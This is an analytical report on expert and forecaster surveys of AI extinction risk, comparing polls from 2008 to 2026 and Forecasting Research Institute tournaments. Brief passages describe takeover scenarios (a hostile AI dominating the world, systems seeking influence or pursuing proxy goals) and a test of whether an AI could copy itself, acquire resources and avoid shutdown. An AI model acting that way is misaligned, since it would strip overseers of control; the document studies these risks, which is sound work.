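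CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* put a related set of questions to a panel of 15 that included Scott Alexander, and then to readers of the EA Forum. The organisers told people to treat their level of agreement as a probability. One reader objected that his answers could run from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on definitions, because he could take "post-AGI" to mean the present or a time that never comes. Another participant changed an answer considerably after learning from the organisers' comment that they had meant something else. A wide spread of answers would be hard to interpret with only 15 panellists and such loosely worded statements.

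Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% for extinction, with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

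These three estimates have different deadlines and conditions. If Williams thought a slowdown had a 50% chance of happening and would remove the danger entirely, his overall estimate would be 35%. People who state their estimates publicly are also a poor sample of their colleagues. The statements are consistent with the range of answers at the summit, but they aren't enough to tell whether opinion has changed since February.

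### The polls of 2008, 2020 and 2021

The oldest poll took place at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median estimates for eight dangers before 2100, five of which appear here.

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
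| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| The biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

The median estimate for a billion deaths is ten times the median for extinction in the case of nuclear war, but the two are equal for AI. This suggests that attendees expected an AI capable of killing a billion people to kill everyone. They also rated AI no more likely to cause extinction than nanotechnology, which Clarke, Carlier and Schuett didn't list as a separate scenario in 2020.

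Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, but some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero, in which case the true medians are lower. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total probability to possibilities listed separately than to the same possibilities grouped together. They plotted each answer as a dot but printed only the medians, so their report gives no numerical measure of disagreement.

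By 2020 there were enough specialists in AI risk to poll them separately. That year, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett got replies from 75 of the 135 researchers they contacted, and in May 2021 Bensinger got replies from 44 of about 117.

| Poll and question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020, existential catastrophe due to AI, no deadline | 23% | 10% |
| August 2020, the same within 50 years | 12% | 5% |
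| May 2021, too little technical safety research | 30% | 20% |
| May 2021, AI systems not doing what their deployers intended | 40% | 30% |

The questions differ too much for these figures, or those from 2008 and 2026, to show a trend.

The 2020 averages imply that the answers varied widely. The median was 10%, so half of the researchers put the risk at 10% or less. For the mean to reach 23%, the other half must have averaged at least 36%.

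The answers that Bensinger mentions individually in *Existential risk from AI survey results* are enough to show that the 2021 results fail the quartile test. On the question about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, one respondent gave only a range. Of the other 43, at least 11 answered 20% or less and at least 13 answered 50% or more, so the middle half of the answers must span at least 25 points, which is too wide to pass.

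The 19 respondents Bensinger quotes averaged about 50% on that question, compared with 40% for all respondents, so their comments alone make the group seem more pessimistic than it was. Bensinger noticed that people who saw a high risk left more comments, but he didn't know why.

### Why the 2020 and 2021 results differ

The mean estimate was 23% in the 2020 poll and 40% on Bensinger's second question, even though the polls were only nine months apart and several organisations took part in both. If the standard deviation was about 30 points in each poll, the difference is three standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

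The 2020 poll's broader definition should have led to higher answers, not lower ones, though its list of options leaned towards low probabilities.

The mix of organisations mattered more, at least for the means. Among people who named an employer in 2021, the mean was 37%. If MIRI's share of them had been 2%, as in 2020, instead of 19%, the mean would have been 29%. MIRI's larger share therefore accounts for more than half of the gap between 37% and 23%.

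MIRI staff made up 19% of the respondents who named an employer, mainly because Bensinger contacted so many of them. They were about 15% of the people he contacted. He sent his poll to MIRI's whole research team and six other groups, whereas the 2020 team contacted at least a dozen organisations.

Unlike the 2020 team, Bensinger surveyed people at OpenAI. They averaged only 21% on the second question, which lowered his result. His list also included people who had recently left OpenAI. They may be in the group that named no employer, which averaged 45%, though that group may include MIRI staff too.

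Bensinger suspected that the two polls reached different kinds of people even within similar organisations. The 2020 team wanted researchers who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI, while he wanted people who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work in the past. He guessed that the 2020 poll would include someone who had spent a day on a careful estimate but mainly worked on pandemics, and that his own would include alignment researchers who had thought little about forecasting. This is plausible, but he had no data on how these groups' estimates differ.

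His reputation may have raised the answers. Some respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, and some had followed the argument on the EA Forum that prompted the poll. They may have moved their answers towards his, or felt less embarrassed about giving a high one. One person who took the 2020 poll recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% to questions on which he expected respected colleagues to say 10%, though he still gave his true estimates.

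Bensinger thought that pessimists avoid publishing their numbers because calling a catastrophe likely makes them sound like prophets of doom, whereas calling the risk small but worrying sounds scientific. If so, anonymous polls should give higher figures than signed estimates. A researcher who kept a database of published estimates replied that three earlier anonymous polls, including those of 2008 and 2020, had given lower figures than Bensinger's. By the researcher's count, Bensinger's result was about the fourth highest of 15 estimates. Since Bensinger's poll and the earlier three were all anonymous, reluctance to speak in public can't explain why their results differed.

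In 2021, 62% of the people Bensinger contacted didn't reply, compared with 44% in the 2020 poll. If those who didn't reply in 2021 would have averaged 15% on the second question, the mean for everyone contacted would have been about 24%, almost the same as the 2020 result. Nobody knows what they would have said. Bensinger found that people who received the poll later were about as likely to reply as those who received it early, but this is little evidence of why people declined.

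The published figures let us estimate the effect of only one of these explanations, the mix of employers. After accounting for it, the means still differ by about six points, a gap small enough to be chance if the two questions had been equivalent. The medians are harder to reconcile, because they differ by more than a factor of two even without MIRI staff and respondents who named no employer.

### Disagreement between and within organisations

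Bensinger's results show large differences between employers:

| Respondents | First question, mean | First question, median | Second question, mean | Second question, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | – | – | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who named an employer other than MIRI (22 people, including OpenAI) | 19% | 10% | 28% | 26% |
| No employer named | – | – | 45% | 35% |

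The other organisations were Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy. DeepMind was on the list, but no respondent named it as an employer.

People close to the field underestimated both the average and the gap between MIRI staff and other respondents. Before publishing the results, Bensinger invited EA Forum readers to predict them. The researcher with the database, whose own answer was 4%, expected MIRI staff to average 40% on the first question and everyone else 7%. The actual averages were 70% and 19%.

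To see how much of the total disagreement lies between these groups, we can split the variance (the square of the standard deviation) into differences between group averages and differences within groups. If we sort respondents into MIRI, other named employers and no named employer, the group averages on the second question imply a standard deviation of about 16 points between groups.

Bensinger did not publish a standard deviation for all the answers combined. If it was between 24 points, as at the 2026 summit, and 31 points, as in the 2024 LessWrong census, differences between the three groups would account for 28% to 46% of the variance, and the standard deviation within the groups would be 18 to 26 points. Knowing where someone works would therefore help predict their estimate, but most of the variation would be within the groups.

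Even the five MIRI respondents disagreed with each other. Their answers had a median of 70% and a mean of 80%, so three must have been between roughly 60% and 70% and the other two at least 90%. The odds at 90% are almost four times the odds at 70%. On the first question, three of the five gave at least 80%, and at least one gave about 55% or less. All five thought that AI systems would probably fail to do what people intended, but they disagreed about how much a huge research effort would help.

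At FHI, one technical safety researcher answered 20% to the first question and 40% to the second, while another answered 10% to both. Two strategy researchers gave answers very close to 10% on both questions, and two members of the general staff gave 10% or 15%. These are only some of FHI's respondents, but the differences among them are large relative to the estimates, since the odds at 40% are six times the odds at 10%.

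Technical researchers seemed more worried than strategy researchers, who study how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. Among respondents at MIRI, FHI, the Berkeley centre and OpenAI, 10 of the 15 who did technical safety research gave more than 10% on the first question, compared with one of the four who did only strategy research. With so few people, this is weak evidence. About 18% of the time, four people picked at random from all 19 would include at most one who gave more than 10%.

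MIRI also complicates the comparison. Bensinger sent the poll to MIRI's research team, so up to half of the ten worried technical researchers may work there. If half do, the technical researchers elsewhere split evenly, and working at MIRI might predict worry better than doing technical work does.

### How the catastrophe would happen

Two people with the same estimate may be afraid of different events. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett designed their 2020 poll mainly to find out which events researchers had in mind. As *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* explains, they asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option:

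- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The organisers called this "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's 2014 book.
- Many AI systems learn to seek influence by accident, and people lose all influence over the future once the systems are capable enough. This comes from Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity gradually loses some of its influence. This is also from Christiano's essay.
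- AI makes a war between humans much worse.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

The mean answers for the five scenarios were between 15% and 18%, and the mean for "other" was 25%. Someone who had no idea and divided the probability equally would have given each of the six options about 17%. Means this similar could indicate that most respondents thought no option much more likely than the rest, or that they disagreed about which was most likely.

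Respondents disagreed about which scenario was most likely. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. Yet 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options, and 51% gave 5% or less to at least two. For the single hostile AI system, the lower quartile was 5% and the upper quartile 20%, a nearly fivefold difference in odds.

The disagreement was well below the maximum possible. The organisers calculated that if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, their answers would have been 28 points from the mean on average. The actual figure was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario.

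Respondents gave widely varying answers and had little confidence in them. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die). Confidence was this low even though the organisers had told people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

Bensinger asked whether researchers who worry about one kind of hostile AI also worry about the others, and the organisers found only weak correlations between scenarios. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems act against human interests, leaving the other half for war, misuse and "other". Most of the "other" scenarios that people described had no public write-up.

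Researchers can agree on the overall risk of an AI catastrophe but disagree about how it would happen. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 20%, but one attributes 70% of that risk to a single hostile system and the other attributes 5%. Their estimates for that scenario are then 14% and 1%. They would probably fund different research, but a poll of total risk alone would show no difference between them.

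The 2026 summit poll has no comparable breakdown, but the organisers asked attendees which risks should get more or fewer resources. On a scale from −2 to +2, attendees gave an average of +0.78 to AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for it. They gave an average of −0.14 to takeover by misaligned AI. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards giving misaligned AI more resources, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards giving it fewer.

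These answers about priority, like the EA Survey's ratings, don't show which takeover the attendees find more likely, since some may think work on misaligned AI already gets enough money. One reader of the results added that some attendees may have imagined a fixed budget and others a growing one.

People also disagree about how likely a loss of control is to lead to extinction. One attendee thought extinction was quite likely if humanity cedes control. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, discussing the results, saw a bigger difference between losing control and extinction. He put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction over the next three centuries. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 9% chance of extinction.

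A much broader panel was no more united about the main danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks in three rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 27% of them named weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, 24% named the centralisation of power and 22% named disinformation. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each would have got 12.5%, so the leading concern had only about twice the support expected by chance.

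The panel judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results within five years. A "catastrophe" could be a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is as much as one very bad hurricane can cost. The panel's apparent near-agreement on a high estimate therefore isn't evidence about the likelihood of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

### Do different timelines explain the disagreement?

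Earlier AGI would leave researchers less time to solve alignment, and summit attendees who expected AGI sooner did tend to give higher estimates of catastrophe. But the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variance in the risk estimates. If all attendees had expected AGI in the same year, the standard deviation of their estimates would have been about 23 points instead of 24.

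The correlation is imprecise because the sample has only 59 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so timelines might explain as much as 23% of the variance or none of it.

One reason for the weak correlation is that attendees mostly agreed about when AGI would arrive. The median year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033, the middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and nobody gave a year after 2045. In Lifland's 2022 forum poll, the median risk was 75% if AGI arrived in 2025–2029 and 65% if it arrived in the 2030s. That 10-point drop is small compared with the 36 points between the quartiles of risk estimates at the summit. Timelines might explain more of the variation in a group that included people who expect AGI in 2090 or never.

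Memos that attendees wrote for the summit suggest other sources of disagreement. Some thought alignment might be solvable, and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour seen in models trained by trial and error. Others thought current models are already misaligned in ways that would be deadly in more capable systems. Some saw handing alignment research over to AI systems as a workable strategy, while others doubted that it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. The organisers didn't ask for probabilities on these points, so nobody can calculate how much of the spread these disagreements explain.

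### Thresholds, trends and expertise

The summit group met the 10% threshold, but that threshold was chosen after the answers were in. Bensinger tested a similar claim more fairly, because he wrote it down in advance. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, the Berkeley centre, OpenAI and DeepMind would give a probability of more than 10% to a claim close to his first question. In 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description (58%) did so.

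This is below both his prediction and the three quarters that the threshold test requires. If the true share had been 80%, a random sample of 19 would contain 11 or fewer such people only about 2% of the time. Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but accepted that the result cast doubt on his original claim. Many people answered exactly 10%, so counting answers of "10% or more" would have given a higher share.

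None of the four polls can be used to test for a trend, because no organiser asked a similar group the same question twice. However, 69% of the 2020 respondents reported that, since their first year in the field, they had lowered their estimate for the scenario of a single hostile AI system. Their estimates moved in the same direction but did not necessarily converge. The organisers added that some respondents may have lowered the figure only because they had come to expect a different catastrophe to happen first.

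The expertise test requires a comparison group with less exposure to the arguments about AI catastrophe. AI Impacts polled one such group, published AI researchers, again in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, the median estimate of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment due to AI was 10% and the mean was 18%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the group split almost evenly at that threshold. The essayist Hanania gives the quartiles in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

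| | Summit attendees, February 2026 | Published AI researchers, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Quartiles | 14%, 25%, 50% | 1%, 10%, 25% |
| Interquartile range | 36 points | 24 points |
| Odds ratio between the quartiles | 6 | 33 |

AI safety leaders disagree more than published AI researchers when measured in percentage points, but much less when measured in odds. The result of the expertise test therefore depends on the scale, and the different wording of the two questions makes it more uncertain. Hanania concludes from the researchers' answers that the field can't agree on anything, and the odds ratio gives his conclusion some support.

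The lowest answers account for much of the contrast. A quarter of the published researchers put the risk at 1% or less, but nobody in the summit results went below 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% has less reason to make a career of reducing it, so the leaders may agree more closely in odds because of who enters the field rather than what people learn there.

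## Whether discussion and forecasting skill bring estimates together

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies in which people with opposing views on AI risk debated it for weeks or months. Unlike a poll, these studies can show whether disagreement persists after discussion. Many participants were superforecasters, so the studies also offer some evidence on whether skilled forecasters see more or less danger than others.

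### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It had four stages:

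1. Participants made their forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, and participants revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could respond to them.

The organisers could not pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so they paid the participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. For questions about dates after 2030, they also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what the others will answer.

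A post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute gives the median estimates for AI. The experts in the table are only the 30 or so who specialised in AI, and "extinction" means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
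| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 had started at 6% and the superforecasters' at 0.5%. The gap between the medians shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the odds ratio fell only from about 13 to 8. All of the narrowing came from the experts, while the superforecasters moved slightly away from them.

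Karger didn't put much weight on even this change. It is statistically significant only if each forecast is independent of the others, and news about AI safety during the tournament may have reassured the experts. A reader of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also noted that 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. If the experts who left were more worried than those who stayed, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

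The two groups differed in their ties to effective altruism as well as in expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The published medians combine experts with and without such ties, so some of the gap between the groups' estimates may reflect the community people belong to rather than what they know.

Recruitment may have made the gap look smaller than it is. Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts had turned down the roughly 50-hour project because they would rather work on reducing the risks. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong.

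Members of the public gave AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. In the same survey, people who saw examples of rare events gave far lower estimates. When the organisers removed the rarest examples for another round, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried showing the examples to superforecasters or experts, so it's unclear how firmly those groups hold their estimates.

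### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The organisers chose 11 "sceptics" from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their views well. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers found them through Open Philanthropy, which was the funder, and through the wider effective altruism community.

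The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history. They could also question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's positions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

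Participants estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

| | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
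| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The odds ratio between the medians fell from about 330 to 210, so the groups remained very far apart. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell. Five sceptics raised their estimates, not counting one who corrected a typing error, and four lowered them.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. One of these three went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and a fifth had come to think that AI would be more likely to take over than to cause a catastrophe as the study defined it. The sixth gave no reason.

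People within each group also disagreed. In the concerned group, the highest odds at the end of the study were about 50 times the lowest, a slightly wider gap than at the start. The sceptics' estimates ranged from one in a million to one in fifty. Each range depends on only two people, but the sceptics' range shows that people in that group could hold very different estimates.

The strict definition explains some of the gap between the groups. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The odds ratio on this question was about 47 rather than 210, which is still very large.

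### The search for a deciding question

The main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most on average. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, made quick forecasts on 33 and studied four in depth.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the concerned group's estimate. If it did not happen, the concerned group would become less worried.

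Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to one of the best questions anyone found would narrow the gap in a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

A question can still be informative for one side. At least half the people in each group had a question whose answer would be worth 5–10% as much to them as an oracle's answer on whether AI would cause a catastrophe. To illustrate, Rosenberg and colleagues describe someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, this person's estimate drops to 6%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 30%.

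But the two sides usually wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems visibly seeking power. Learning about AI's near-term economic effects or many measures of its abilities would have changed few estimates, though these feature heavily in public debate. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds.

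### More agreement over a thousand years

Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. However, they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median answer was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

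The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including AI halving the human population or making people's lives miserable. The sceptics put the combined probability at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%, an odds ratio of only 1.6.

This is the closest the two groups came to agreeing on a high estimate, though it is not an estimate of extinction risk. The organisers listed several outcomes separately and added up the answers. Unpacking bias may therefore have raised the totals, especially for the sceptics, since small numbers are easy to round up.

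In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the risk of extinction, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. Their answers showed a similar pattern.

| Question about extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.4 |

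The groups come somewhat closer when they assume AGI, and much closer when the deadline is a century later. Part of their disagreement is therefore about how soon an advanced AI would become deadly, though a 2100 deadline makes it look like a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous at all.

The superforecasters and experts in the tournament also had similar priorities. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the main global risks. Karger wondered whether it would be more useful to look for agreement on policies than on probabilities.

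### Why so few people changed their minds

Poor discussion may be one reason the tournament did not bring estimates together. Participants who commented on the results complained that replies took over a week, that their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that a single forecast could take 90 minutes. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that he would have preferred to focus on a few central questions, but the organisers spread the debate over 59. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him as saying that he met many superforecasters who thought recent progress in AI was hype, and no one with substantial expertise in machine learning.

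The adversarial collaboration fixed most of these problems, but few participants changed their minds. By the end, participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Karger saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have led to agreement, though nobody has tried it.

The way the organisers chose the sceptics may make people seem harder to persuade than they are. All 11 had already spent months in the tournament, where they could meet worried experts, and had finished with low estimates, so anyone persuaded during the tournament would not have qualified.

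**Different starting assumptions** are a more convincing explanation. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within 80 years unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

Such differences can persist even when people see the same evidence. If two people agree on how strong the evidence is, they multiply their odds by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds doesn't change. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and a concerned person who puts it at 20% both see alarming evidence that multiplies their odds by 100. The sceptic moves to 11% and the concerned person to 96%, so the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 85. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would leave both below 0.3%.

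The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people can't knowingly disagree if they start from the same assumptions and know one another's conclusions and rationality. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the condition of identical starting assumptions problematic, and the two groups in the collaboration clearly didn't meet it.

The two groups also differed in how much they **trusted theory**. The concerned participants gave weight to arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future and wanted demonstrations. Karger recalled an exchange in the tournament in which an expert based a forecast on Toby Ord's book about existential risk. A superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion, and the two got no further.

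**Weak incentives** could also keep people from reconsidering. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, it reports that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

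The contrast between near and distant forecasts is weak evidence, because anyone who sincerely expects the danger to come later would answer the same way. The overestimates are stronger evidence, but people who mostly talk to others who are worried could make that mistake without treating evidence in a biased way. Scott Alexander also doubted that the rewards had distorted the results much. Most of the prize money was for things other than predicting extinction, and he thought few people would misreport a 3% estimate for such a small gain.

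**A lack of decisive evidence** would produce the same result even among open-minded people with good incentives. In months of work, the two sides found no crux that would close much of the gap by 2030, which supports this explanation. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends assessing how strong the evidence for a predicted harm is, separately from the evidence against it. A sceptic's estimate of 0.1% doesn't show by itself whether the sceptic has strong evidence of safety or just no evidence of danger.

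These explanations can all be partly true, and the two studies can't measure how much each contributes. The explanation based on the sceptics' expectations about the pace of change has the most direct support, because the groups came much closer when the deadline moved. Small changes of mind also occur in debates outside AI. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% said that it was complicated.

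### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions with early deadlines, so the organisers could check whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's first review, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results.

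Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat simple rules that predict no change or extend the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

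Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
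| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts did better on all four, but these results don't show that they are right about extinction. They may have done better because they expect technology of every kind to advance quickly. On clean energy, that expectation made them less accurate than the superforecasters. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts did so by more.

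Across all participants, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The more accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the rest.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, gives a different result. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%, which was lower than the median for all superforecasters. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at guessing other superforecasters' answers, and many of them know one another. The method may therefore reward familiarity with a group as much as good judgement about the future.

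Successful forecasters don't all give low estimates. A reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, and the forecasting site Metaculus both put the risk from AI higher than the tournament's superforecasters did. Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, if no other catastrophe came first. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a takeover need not kill anyone, but the different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap.

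### Why short-range skill may not carry over

These results count against the claim that skilled reasoners converge on a high estimate of extinction risk. The tournament's superforecasters had a median well below 1%, and months of debate with more worried people didn't raise it. The results don't show convergence on a low estimate either, since Samotsvety's forecasters are skilled too and the estimates of the sceptics in the collaboration differed by a factor of thousands.

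The weight that the superforecasters' low median deserves depends on whether their skill extends to this question. They earned their reputation on questions such as who would win foreign elections and how the price of gold would move. In one large project that compared them with other forecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Most things change little over such a short period, so someone who habitually bets against dramatic change will build up a good record. The no-change rule also did well on the tournament's own early questions, over two or three years. The same habit leads to a low estimate of extinction by 2100 whether or not the risk is low.

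Forecasters also improve by finding out that they were wrong. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting contests are poorly suited to the subject because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find. Most research on forecasting concerns events with probabilities between 20% and 80%, so it offers little evidence on whether people can distinguish 0.4% from 3%. Waiting won't reveal who was right either, because humanity reaching 2100 safely is only about 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' median as on the AI experts'.

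The two groups agree on risks that have a long record. Both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes at about 0.004%. Respondents to the LessWrong census also gave answers similar to one another's when they had past cases to go on. Forecasting skill seems to include using such records well, but no such record exists for machines more capable than people.

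More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, the experts will have been much closer on when AGI arrives. That wouldn't settle how dangerous AGI is, which the two sides disputed even when asked to assume it had arrived.

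## What agreement among careful reasoners would prove

Someone who cites the estimates of rationalists, effective altruists or AI safety researchers as evidence that the risk is high relies on an argument with four premises:

1. These people reason well.
2. They reached their views independently of one another.
3. They didn't join the group, or answer the survey, because of those views.
4. They agree that the risk is high.

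The conclusion is that the risk is probably high.

If "agree" means giving similar numbers, the polls don't support the last premise, because the middle half of the answers at the 2026 summit ran from 14% to 50%. But at least three quarters of the answers were 14% or higher, and many people would call that agreement that the risk is high.

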